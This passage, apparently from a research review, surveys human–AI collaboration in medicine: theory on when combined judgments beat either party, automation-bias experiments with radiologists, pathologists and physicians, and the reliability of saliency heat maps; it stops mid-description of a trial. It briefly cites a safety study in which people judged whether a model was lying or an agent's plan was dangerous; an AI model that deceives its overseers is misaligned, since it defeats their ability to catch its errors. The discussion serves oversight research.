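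Seven data sets are too few to settle the matter, and researchers simulated the AI in five of them. In a simulation, the researchers decide where the AI goes wrong, which affects how often it and the participants are wrong on the same cases. Both real systems showed synergy, but the largest gain, on spinal X-rays, comes from only 12 images.

*Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* (Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues, 2022) reports the original colon experiment, in which 21 endoscopists diagnosed 504 video clips of growths, first without the AI's opinion and then, at least two weeks later, with it. Correct advice multiplied the odds of a right diagnosis by 3.48, while wrong advice divided them by 1.85, so the doctors responded selectively, as synergy requires. But some of the changed diagnoses had nothing to do with the AI, because doctors sometimes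 read the same image differently on another day.

Even the endoscopists' lead over this AI depends on how the AI is scored. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalysed the experiment, puts the AI's accuracy at 79% rather than 73%. The lower figure is probably based on what the endoscopists thought the AI had concluded, because its output could change from frame to frame. At 79%, the AI would have been slightly more accurate than the endoscopists, and the pair's lead over it would shrink to about one percentage point.

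### No fixed rule is safe everywhere

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that no fixed formula can safely choose between a person's view and the AI's in every setting. This limits the use of formulas to make the choice for people who are poor at it.

The theorem covers yes-or-no decisions in which each party gives a calibrated probability for every case. A rule turns these probabilities into an answer, for example by averaging them or by following whoever is more confident. If a rule is never less accurate than the *worse* of the two parties in any setting, it must always follow the same party, except when the other is completely certain. Any rule that really combines the two views will therefore be less accurate than both parties in at least one setting.

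Campagner and colleagues summarise this as a result about rules that use only each party's overall accuracy. The result is stronger, because the rule can also use each party's probability for the case at hand.

A made-up clinic with 18 patients, adapted from the construction in the proof, shows how this can happen. The rule is to follow whoever's estimate is further from 50%.

| Patients | Truth | Doctor's probability | Model's probability | Rule's answer |
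|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ill | 25% | 67% | healthy |
| 6 | healthy | 25% | 0% | healthy |
| 1 | healthy | 0% | 67% | healthy |
| 2 | ill | 67% | 25% | healthy |
| 6 | healthy | 0% | 25% | healthy |
| 1 | healthy | 67% | 0% | healthy |

The doctor and the model are both calibrated. Each gives a 25% chance of illness to eight patients, two of whom are ill, and a 67% chance to three patients, two of whom are ill. Each alone makes 3 mistakes. The rule makes 4 because it misses every ill patient, and averaging the probabilities gives the same 4 mistakes.

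Someone with past records from this clinic could avoid all of these errors, because the patient is ill whenever one party says 25% and the other says 67%. But neither party can infer this from its own probability alone, and in another clinic the same combination could mean that the patient is healthy. From its calibration, each party can know how often it is right overall, but not how often it is right when the other disagrees.

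The exception for certainty suggests one workable arrangement, in which one party decides and the other steps in only for obvious errors. But the threshold for stepping in is very high, because a doctor who is 95% sure may be right much less than 95% of the time when the AI disagrees.

The theorem does not rule out synergy. It applies to a fixed rule that uses only the probabilities, whereas a radiologist can look at the scan again. It also assumes that simple accuracy is the measure of performance. If the goal is instead a good probability, scored by squared error, averaging the two parties' probabilities never does worse than the worse party. According to Peng and colleagues, other methods of combining judgments can succeed when the predictions are independent or when there are data on how the parties' predictions relate to each other and to the truth. They recommend collecting the data,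 because nobody can guarantee that a doctor and a model are independent.

### How different do the mistakes have to be?

The overlap between the two parties' mistakes sets a ceiling on what any method can achieve. Suppose each party is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and φ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. Then

Pr(both wrong) = *e*² + φ*e*(1 − *e*)

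A perfect chooser always picks the right party when there is one, so it fails only when both are wrong. If each party is right 65% of the time, the perfect chooser would be right 88% of the time if the correlation between their errors (φ) were 0, about 78% if it were 0.41 and about 74% if it were 0.60.

The last two correlations come from Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous or whether a model was lying. The correlation was 0.41 between people and a model but 0.60 between two models, Sonnet and Gemini, so a person had more to add to a model than a second model did.

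Majority votes of three people were right on 62.5% of the items, and Sonnet was right on 65.3%. The majority vote was right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7%, so a perfect method of choosing between them would have reached 78.0%. That possible gain is probably larger than usual, because the researchers selected tasks on which models did badly. Yet even the best rules they tried for choosing between the two answers scored, on average, 0.3 points below the better single source.

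A gap in accuracy between the two members further limits how much the pair can gain. If an AI is right 95% of the time, a person can correct it in at most 5% of cases, however original their thinking. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, measured how close in accuracy the two need to be. They had 145 people and five image-recognition models identify objects in distorted photographs, then used a statistical model to combine the answers in pairs. Their standard was stricter than synergy, because a person paired with a machine had to beat both a pair of people and a pair of machines.

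The confidence of a person and a machine correlated at about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 for two people and 0.65 to 0.75 for two machines. This difference let mixed pairs win even when one member was somewhat weaker, so a machine that is less accurate than a person can still help them more than a second person would. But this worked only within a narrow band of accuracy. The band would be wider if people's and machines' judgments were uncorrelated, though a large enough gap in accuracy would still rule out a gain.

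Confidence ratings helped as well. On the most distorted images, a mixed pair was right 63.6% of the time when the formula used only the two answers, and 74.8% of the time when it also used both parties' confidence and their typical errors for each kind of object. The formula had learned this from images with known answers, the kind of data Peng and colleagues call for.

Without such data, overlapping errors do more damage. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, studied a forecaster who knows only that the AI's signal has some minimum covariance δ with the truth. They asked when the forecaster can be sure of improving on their own forecast, which is augmentation rather than synergy. In their basic model, a guaranteed gain exists only if

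γ < δ × (share of the variance in the person's signal that is noise)

where γ is the largest possible covariance between the person's errors and the AI's. Errors that are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions always pass this test. If the errors go in the same direction, the person can be sure of a gain only if their own signal is noisy enough or the AI's is informative enough.

Byun and Wilder then compared people's forecasts with those of GPT-5. The human and model errors had a correlation of 0.96 on questions about future events and 0.22 on the results of social science experiments. Some correlation is unavoidable, since a real surprise makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Prompts that asked the model to think differently produced a negative correlation in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task. In that combination, the combined forecast had about 6% less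 squared error than the best forecast from the human signal alone.

People may also fail to notice that the AI's information overlaps with their own. Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of a disease, and the doctor sees a blood test that triples the odds, which raises the chance to 43%. An AI that has read the same test also reports 43%. This tells the doctor nothing new, but a doctor who treats the AI as an independent second opinion will triple the odds again and arrive at 69%. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, show mathematically how this double counting affects the pair. With little overlap in information, the doctor benefits from the AI. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the doctor's judgment worse, and only a stronger one helps. With heavy overlap, the best choice is always either the doctor alone or the AI alone.

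These results suggest that a slightly less accurate model may help users more than the most accurate one available if it has access to evidence they lack or was trained on the cases they get wrong. Developers should therefore aim for these qualities as well as accuracy. Users also need a way to recognise the cases where the model is more likely than they are to be right, so a hospital should record when the two disagree and which judgment turned out to be correct.

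The aid must also leave the person's independent knowledge intact. Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of AI help and found that both made people's errors more like the model's. On items that Sonnet got wrong, people were right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% with Sonnet's help. On items that Gemini got wrong, the figures were 36.2% and 21.8%. The comparison was not randomised, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. The change was hard to see in overall accuracy, which was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with Sonnet and 64.5% with Gemini, because people with help did better on the items that the models got right.

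## Why do experts follow wrong advice and discount right advice?

Shi and colleagues found that people who saw a model's answers went on to make more of the model's mistakes. In experiments, radiologists, pathologists and other doctors have also followed wrong advice that they might otherwise have rejected, and they have given too little weight to advice that was better than their own judgment.

### Wrong categories on a mammogram

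Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to classify. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI, on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging findings. The category helps doctors decide what to do next. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right category. The group sizes come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America.

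| Experience | Readers | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestions were right. Experience helped when the suggestions were wrong, but even the most experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years of practice, chose the right category less than half the time. Inexperienced readers were the most likely to accept a suggested category that was too high.

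These falls probably overstate automation bias. The two columns cover different mammograms, so radiologists might have misclassified some of the 12 even without a suggestion. Ten correct suggestions in a row may also have encouraged trust, although a good model's correct suggestions would have much the same effect in a clinic. AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* describes a study from Milan in which readers followed deliberately wrong recommendations in about a third of cases, so the size of the effect varies.

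### Looking less at what the AI left unmarked

Wrong categories cause *errors of commission*, in which a person adopts a wrong output. An aid can also cause *errors of omission*, in which a person misses something because the aid did not flag it.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) used eye-tracking to study how mammogram readers respond to two kinds of AI mistake, missed cancers and false alarms. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with Lunit's AI software, which marked any region with a suspicion score of at least 10 out of 100. The researchers chose a set with many AI mistakes, including 14 cancers that the software missed and 14 healthy women whose images it marked.

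On the 14 missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from ten cancers found to five or six.

The readers also moved their eyes a little differently with AI. On the missed cancers, they made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with AI and 0.47 without. In cases with false marks, the average fixation lasted 0.54 seconds with AI and 0.56 without. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes Taib and colleagues, who infer that readers searched less when the AI failed to mark the right area, and so missed cancers. That is plausible, but differences of 4% to 6% seem too small to explain the whole fall in sensitivity. Readers may also have seen a suspicious area and dismissed it because it had no mark.

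Even when the AI falsely marked healthy women's mammograms, readers correctly cleared more of these women with AI (39%) than without it (21%). AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the software put three marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something suspicious on it when working alone, but only two did so with AI. The low scores may have reassured them.

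Both results could also have occurred because readers became less willing to call women back in the second round, which would make them miss more cancers and clear more healthy women. The experiment cannot rule this out because everyone read without AI first. However, Hall reports that eye movements changed only when the AI was wrong, which a general change in habits would not easily explain.

An aid that directs attention can also help. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists using AI detected breast cancer more accurately, and spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. This makes the search more efficient when the AI has marked the cancer, but takes attention away from any cancer it hasn't marked.

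### Anchoring on a number

*Anchoring* is giving too much weight to the first piece of information one receives, such as a number on a screen. Pathologists are a good group for studying anchoring because they often estimate quantities by eye, including the percentage of cells in a tissue sample that are tumour cells. Some genetic tests can miss a mutation if the sample has too little tumour DNA, and a pathologist who overestimates this percentage may send such a sample for testing.

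*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images. They worked alone first, then repeated the task two weeks later with estimates from a real AI model. In each round, half the images had a 10-second countdown. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing.

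The AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But in 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI (about 7%), an expert who had been right alone moved to the wrong side of the 25% threshold after seeing a wrong AI estimate. The AI corrected a wrong answer in only 29 cases. Judged by that threshold, switching to the AI's side did slightly more harm than good, even though the estimates became more accurate on average.

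The 7% figure can make automation bias look rarer than it is, because it counts all estimates, including those where the AI was right. In the colitis data from Campagner and colleagues, people gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one in 3% of all cases, but in 22% of the cases where only the person was right at first.

Experts made 19 of these harmful switches with the countdown and 19 without, so time pressure did not make them more common. The average error in these switches was larger with the countdown (27.8 points against 19.4), but with so few cases the difference could be chance. There is better evidence that the countdown made experts rely more on the AI in general.

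Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, analysed the same experiment for anchoring. A common measure is the *weight of advice*, which compares how far a person moved with how far away the advice was:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 20%, the AI gives 40%, and the pathologist settles on 30%, the weight of advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it completely.

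On a modified version of this measure, the experts' average was 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it. The modified version ignores the direction of change, so it overstates reliance when people simply give a different answer the second time. If the pathologist in the example had gone down to 10%, away from the AI, the measure would still be 0.25. But in a separate statistical model that accounts for direction, the AI's estimate still had nearly as much influence as the expert's own first estimate, and more under time pressure.

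A weight near 0.5 is not necessarily irrational. Rosbach and colleagues note that giving equal weight to good, independent advice is generally sensible, and that people typically move only about 30% of the way toward the advice. Time pressure does not always increase reliance, since some other experiments found the opposite. A countdown on each image also poorly imitates a pathologist's usual time pressure, which comes from the number of samples waiting.

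### Planted errors in a chatbot's advice

A language model can give a wrong diagnosis along with a fluent argument for it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested whether such advice misleads doctors who have learned about AI and can choose whether to consult it.

*When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six fictitious cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either error-free advice or advice with deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, and those who received flawed advice did significantly worse.

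Training and a free choice therefore did not fully protect these doctors. But the trial does not show how much worse they did than they would have with no chatbot. The other group had error-free advice, so the difference between the groups includes both the benefit of good advice and the harm of bad advice.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial, tested whether warnings help. In the trial, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice for three of the cases contained planted errors. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw the chatbot's benchmark accuracy, plus a rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation, based on the average assessment of three other language models. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% CI 1.4 to 13.9).

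The result suggests that doctors can use a warning about a particular piece of advice. It does not show that they could have spotted the errors themselves with more effort, because the ratings gave them new information. The trial tested the two cues together, so the benefit could have come from either or both.

### A better model that brought no gain

The pathologists in the countdown experiment followed some wrong advice, but when the AI disagreed with them, they more often stayed on their own side of the 25% threshold, whether or not the AI was right. Radiologists may do something similar in ordinary practice. Lunit (2025) announced a study of real-world breast screening in which its AI identified more cancers but radiologists recalled fewer of those cases. The company called this a trust gap, but it has a commercial interest in that interpretation, and radiologists have good reason to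 be cautious about flags when most of the flagged women are healthy.

The most detailed study of under-reliance comes from Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists always saw the X-ray, and the researchers varied two other things:

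| | No AI | AI |
|---|---|---|
| **No clinical history** | X-ray only | X-ray and AI |
| **Clinical history** | X-ray and history | X-ray, history and AI |

The clinical history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI had only the X-ray and gave a probability for each possible finding. The two broad findings in the main analysis were cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart or the centre of the chest. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the average opinion of five chest specialists.

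The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its AUC was 0.85, meaning that 85% of the time it gives a patient with a finding a higher probability than a patient without it. An ideal combination of the AI's and a radiologist's probabilities would have reached 0.88, so the radiologists had useful information that the AI's probabilities didn't capture.

Yet showing the radiologists the AI's predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, even though it moved their own predictions about 18% closer to the AI's. Showing them clinical history did improve their accuracy, reducing the average distance between their probabilities and the specialists' verdict by 4.0%.

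Gains and losses roughly cancel out in the average. Seeing the AI's probability made radiologists more accurate when it was near zero and less accurate when it was in the middle of the range. The AI also helped radiologists who had been unsure and harmed those who had been confident that a finding was absent. That last comparison is less reliable, because people who give an extreme answer at first often give a less extreme one on a second reading, with or without AI.

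Agarwal and colleagues randomly offered some of the radiologists a bonus for accuracy, and it made no significant difference, so lack of effort is not an obvious explanation. Distrust does not explain it well either, since only 16% said afterwards that they thought the AI was inaccurate. The radiologists had also studied 50 examples of its output before they started.

### Counting the same shadow twice

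More information should not make an ideal reasoner less accurate on average. The AI's middling predictions did make radiologists less accurate, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for mistakes in how the radiologists combined those predictions with their own judgment.

The model they used works with odds. A 10% chance of disease means odds of 1 to 9, because for every patient with the disease there are nine without it. A new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more common that evidence is in people with the disease than in people without it. In logarithms, the multiplication becomes addition:

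log(final odds) = *d* × log(radiologist's own odds) + *b* × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction)

An ideal reasoner has *b* = *d* = 1. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the two weights from cases that the same radiologist had assessed both with and without AI. The radiologists gave their own judgment nearly full weight (*d* = 0.88) but gave the AI's prediction much less (*b* = 0.26). An AI prediction that should have multiplied the odds by 6 multiplied them by only about 1.6. The researchers call this underweighting automation neglect.

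The radiologists' second mistake was to treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both were based on the same X-ray. This is the double counting that Amin and colleagues modelled.

Suppose that 10% of patients have a disease. A radiologist sees a shadow with a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises the chance of disease to 31%. The AI analyses the same shadow and gives a result with a likelihood ratio of 6, which by itself would raise the chance to 40%. If the two findings were independent, the radiologist could multiply the ratios to get 24, which gives a 73% chance. But the findings overlap. If their true combined ratio is only 8, the correct chance is 47%.

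| | Calculation | Odds | Chance of disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 1/9 × 4 | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| AI alone | 1/9 × 6 | 6 to 9 | 40% |
| Both, counted as independent | 1/9 × 4 × 6 | 24 to 9 | 73% |
| Both, allowing for overlap | 1/9 × 8 | 8 to 9 | 47% |

In this example, underweighting the AI partly corrects the double counting. A radiologist who multiplied the odds by 1.6 instead of 6 would estimate about 41%, much closer to the correct answer than 73%. Advising radiologists to trust the AI more could therefore make them less accurate, unless they also learn to allow for the overlap.

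Ignoring the overlap can move a radiologist in the wrong direction. Suppose again that 10% of patients have the disease, but this time the shadow leads the radiologist to estimate a 50% chance, and the AI gives 30%. If the AI usually gives a higher figure for shadows this suspicious, 30% is mildly reassuring, and the right estimate might be 40%. But a radiologist who treats the AI's figure as independent evidence, with a *b* of 0.26, would go up to 59%, because 30% is three times the usual rate.

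Something like this happened in the experiment. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw it raised their own probabilities on average, while an ideal reasoner would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the radiologists' assessments by what would happen if they treated the AI as independent. Their errors changed as follows when they saw the AI's prediction, on a scale where the average error was 0.22:

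| Treating the AI as independent would ... | Share of assessments | Change in error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| understate its evidence, or get it right | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| overstate its evidence | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| point in the wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

The three changes, weighted by their shares, add up to almost zero, which fits the lack of an average gain. Underweighting alone could not produce this pattern. Agarwal and colleagues prove that someone whose one mistake is giving the AI too little weight can only benefit from seeing its predictions.

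The model describes how radiologists' answers changed, not what they were thinking. Agarwal and colleagues did not preregister this part of the analysis, though a version in which radiologists allowed for the overlap fitted the data much worse. They also tested a simpler explanation, that radiologists fear liability and so report the higher of their own probability and the AI's. That cannot be right in general, because radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI gave a probability near zero.

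### Which experts benefit?

In the same experiment, 48% of the radiologists became more accurate with AI, so the average change of roughly zero combines gains for many with losses for many others. If a hospital knew in advance who would gain, it could offer the AI to those radiologists and give the others more training.

Agarwal and colleagues cite an analysis of their data by Yu and colleagues (2024), which covered 140 of the radiologists. Years of experience did not reliably predict who would benefit from AI assistance, and neither did specialising in chest imaging, having used AI before, or accuracy without AI.

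Radiologists' accuracy without AI can easily seem to predict how much AI helps them when it doesn't. A radiologist who has an unlucky day without AI will probably do better on the same cases next time, even if the AI contributes nothing, so weak readers seem to benefit most. The analysis avoided this error by measuring skill on one set of cases and the benefit of AI on another, and the relationship disappeared.

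This seems to conflict with the mammography experiment, where experience gave some protection against wrong suggestions. But experts who resist wrong advice don't necessarily benefit from advice overall. In the pathology experiment, experts with more experience relied less on the AI, as did those who had been more confident in their unaided estimates. Experts who are cautious in this way also reject some correct advice.

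Knowing one's own limits may matter more. Martin (2026), cited by Agarwal and colleagues, found that radiologists gained more from AI if they judged their own ability more accurately. Someone who knows which findings they tend to get wrong has a better basis for deciding when to defer to the AI.

### How one habit can cause both errors

An expert can make both errors by giving the AI's advice the same weight every time. Suppose a pathologist always moves halfway towards the AI's estimate. She first estimates that 30% of the cells are tumour cells, the AI gives 10%, and she settles on 20%. If the true figure is 30%, she has followed wrong advice and crossed the 25% threshold. If it is 10%, she has given right advice too little weight and is still 10 points too high. In both cases, her mistake is that she does not adjust for how reliable the AI is on that image.

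Whether an AI's misses or its false alarms do more harm depends partly on the task. A reader can inspect a marked spot on a mammogram and dismiss it, but a missed cancer has no mark to prompt a second look. This may be why the AI's misses did more harm than its false marks in the eye-tracking study. But in the chest X-ray data, AI probabilities that were too high did more harm than ones that were too low by the same amount.

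The form of the advice probably matters too. In the mammography experiment, the advice was a finished answer on the scale radiologists had to use, so they could accept it unchanged. In the chest X-ray experiment, the advice was a set of probabilities that radiologists had to combine with their own estimates, so they could underweight the advice or double-count evidence. The experiments also used different images, models and error rates, so comparing them cannot show how much of the difference in results came from the form of the advice. A heat map could also make a wrong answer more convincing by appearing to show evidence for it.

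Confidence affects how much people rely on advice. Pathologists who were sure of their unaided estimates tended to rely less on the AI, which helps only if their confidence is justified. Those who felt more confident while using the AI tended to rely on it more. That confidence may have come partly from agreeing with the AI, in which case it would not show whether the AI was right.

The overall effect of AI support depends on how often the AI is wrong. It was wrong on 12 of the last 40 mammograms in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, and on 28 of 60 in that by Taib and colleagues. Suppose that in ordinary screening an AI misses one cancer in ten, and that readers' sensitivity on those cancers falls by 32 percentage points, as it did in the eye-tracking study. Their overall sensitivity would then fall by about 3 points, and a modest improvement on the other 90% of cancers could outweigh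 that. This is how AI support could raise sensitivity in the MASAI trial even if it made radiologists worse at finding the cancers it missed.

Pesapane's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* draws a similar contrast between the eye-tracking study and one published a week later in the same journal, in which AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection towards the level of breast specialists. Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, attributes the difference to the people reading alongside the AI. A simpler explanation is that the eye-tracking result covers only cancers the AI missed, while the later result covers cancer detection as a whole.

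Rarer mistakes could also be harder to catch, because readers have less reason to stay alert. Experiments with many planted errors cannot measure this. Hall quotes an editorial in which the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced readers who are used to a good system might not notice when a software update changes its performance. Clauser recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of images representing its own patients.

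## Do marks and heat maps on an image help people catch errors?

Two kinds of overlay look much alike on a screen. A *detection mark*, such as a box on a mammogram, shows where the software found something suspicious, and it is wrong if nothing abnormal is there. A *saliency map*, or heat map, uses colour to show which parts of an image most affected a model's output. It is wrong if the coloured area had little effect on the output, even if that area contains a tumour.

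An accurate heat map may colour healthy tissue if the model based its answer on it. The main argument for showing heat maps to doctors is that they can reveal when a model has done this. If a model diagnoses pneumonia and the map colours the patient's shoulder, the doctor has a reason to reject the diagnosis.

People also use heat maps as detection marks. To train a model that locates a disease, developers need radiologists to outline it on thousands of images, but they can make a heat map from a model that only labels whole images. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, describe this shortcut as the norm in medical imaging research and industry.

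### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced a method that researchers still use widely. It works on convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through layers of pattern detectors. Each detector in the last of these layers produces a *feature map*, a coarse grid with high values where its pattern appears. Grad-CAM combines these grids into one:

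1. Choose a diagnosis, such as pneumonia, and run the image through the model to get its score for that diagnosis.
2. For each cell of each feature map, calculate the *gradient*, which is how fast the score would change if the value in that cell rose slightly.
3. Average the gradients across each feature map to get a single weight for it.
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add the results together, and replace any negative totals with zero.
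5. Stretch the grid to the size of the image and colour it.

In symbols, with *y* for the score, *A*ₖ for feature map *k* and *Z* for the number of cells in it, the weight and the heat map are

αₖ = (1/*Z*) × (sum over all cells of ∂*y*/∂*A*ₖ)

heat map = max(0, Σ αₖ*A*ₖ)

Here is a made-up example with two feature maps of four cells each.

| | Upper left | Upper right | Lower left | Lower right |
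|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map 1 (weight 0.5) | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Feature map 2 (weight −0.2) | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted sum | −0.6 | 0.1 | 2.0 | −0.2 |
| Heat map | 0 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0 |

The heat map would show the lower left of the image in bright colours. The upper left counted against pneumonia, but it would look the same as an area that made no difference.

A heat map can easily look sensible when the model's answer is wrong, because it shows where the model found its evidence but not how the model interpreted it. If a model mistakes fluid from heart failure for pneumonia, for example, the map may highlight exactly the patch of lung that a radiologist would examine. Grad-CAM will also produce a map for any diagnosis the user chooses. Saporta and colleagues made ten maps for every X-ray, one for each condition they studied.

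Heat maps are coarse. Grad-CAM's grid is often only 14 cells wide and 14 high, and software stretches it over an X-ray about 2,000 pixels across. Each cell then covers roughly 143 by 143 pixels, which could contain a small nodule and a lot of healthy lung.

Selvaraju and colleagues found that heat maps helped untrained people tell a stronger model from a weaker one, even when both gave the same answers. The maps came from Guided Grad-CAM, which sharpens Grad-CAM's coarse map by multiplying it by a more detailed one from another method, Guided Backpropagation.

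### Does the map depend on what the model learned?

If a heat map explains a model, it should change when the model does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained model's learned settings with random numbers, one layer at a time, and compared the heat maps before and after. They also trained models on images with shuffled labels, so that the models could only memorise the answers, and compared their heat maps with those of models trained on the correct labels.

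Grad-CAM and a simple map of the gradients passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Their maps hardly changed even after the researchers randomised the whole model, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without having learned anything. With some other methods, the shape of a bird was still visible after the researchers randomised several layers. People therefore can't reliably judge whether a heat map explains anything by looking at it.

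*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) counters that the result depends on the images. If a photograph contains only a bird, a map may highlight the bird whatever the model has learned. In the paper's tests, each image contained two objects, only one of which determined the right label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant object and passed. A method that fails the original tests may therefore still be informative on other tasks.

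A map that passes by changing when researchers scramble the model must depend on the model somehow, but it could still highlight the wrong areas. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the first test to a vision transformer designed to be easier to interpret. Vision transformers are a newer type of model that processes an image as a set of patches. The maps changed considerably by one measure of similarity and less by another. The paper says the low similarity suggests that the model really uses the highlighted regions, but the test can't establish that.

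A more direct test keeps only the most highlighted parts of an image and checks whether the model still gives its original answer. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* reports a test of this kind on chest X-rays, in which Grad-CAM scored 0.594, a random selection of pixels scored 0.683, and the best method scored 0.735. But Grad-CAM's maps looked more focused and did better on a related measure, so the paper advises caution about the test, and hospitals have no agreed measure for choosing between heat maps.

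### Does the map point to the disease?

A heat map could still be useful as a detection mark if it reliably covered the disease. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) compared heat maps from eight methods with expert outlines on chest X-rays. It scored each map from 0 to 1, with higher scores for covering the abnormality without colouring anything else. It also scored models trained specifically to locate abnormalities, and a fixed map made by averaging the outlines from other patients.

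| | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained to find the location | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| Best heat map method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Fixed average map | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Worst heat map method | 0.024 | 0.160 |

The fixed map is the same for every patient, so it contains no information about the individual X-ray. Yet only XRAI did significantly better than the fixed map. But XRAI failed the randomisation test, because its maps from a scrambled model still looked too much like the originals. Guided Backpropagation passed that test here, although it had failed in the experiments by Adebayo and colleagues.

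Arun and colleagues also trained the same type of model twice and compared the resulting heat maps. For collapsed lungs, the two sets of maps had a similarity of at most 0.643, compared with 0.976 for models trained to outline the abnormality. A doctor who had learned to read one version's heat maps might therefore have to learn again after a software update. The mismatch is not necessarily a fault, because two good models may use different evidence. If users want to know where an abnormality is, Arun and colleagues recommend training a model to locate it.

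Saporta and colleagues compared heat maps from seven methods with reference outlines that radiologists drew for ten findings. A second group of radiologists also drew outlines, to show how closely people agree with each other. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but its overlap with the reference outlines was on average 27% lower than the second group's, and 76% lower for lung lesions. It did worst on small or irregularly shaped abnormalities, and readers may need the most help with small ones. On two findings, however, it matched the reference outlines better than the second group did.

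A model can correctly identify what is in an image while its heat map highlights something else. Saporta and colleagues' model was very good at recognising X-rays that showed medical devices such as tubes (AUC 0.969), but the hottest point on the map fell on the device only 36% of the time. The model may have relied on some other clue in the image, in which case the map has revealed a real problem, or it may have used the device and the map is wrong, in which case a doctor might reject a correct answer. Saporta and colleagues point out that the mismatch alone doesn't show which explanation is true.

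Radiologists' outlines may be the wrong standard for judging a heat map. *MedicalPatchNet*, which proposes a model with a built-in explanation, gives the example of an enlarged heart. A radiologist outlines the whole heart, but a model may need only its edges, so an accurate heat map would score badly against the outline. Conversely, if a model detects fractures from the letters that mark left and right on an X-ray, a heat map that highlights the bones will look sensible but be false.

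### Can doctors use a heat map to spot a bad model?

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested the main argument for heat maps by giving clinicians a deliberately faulty model. The 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

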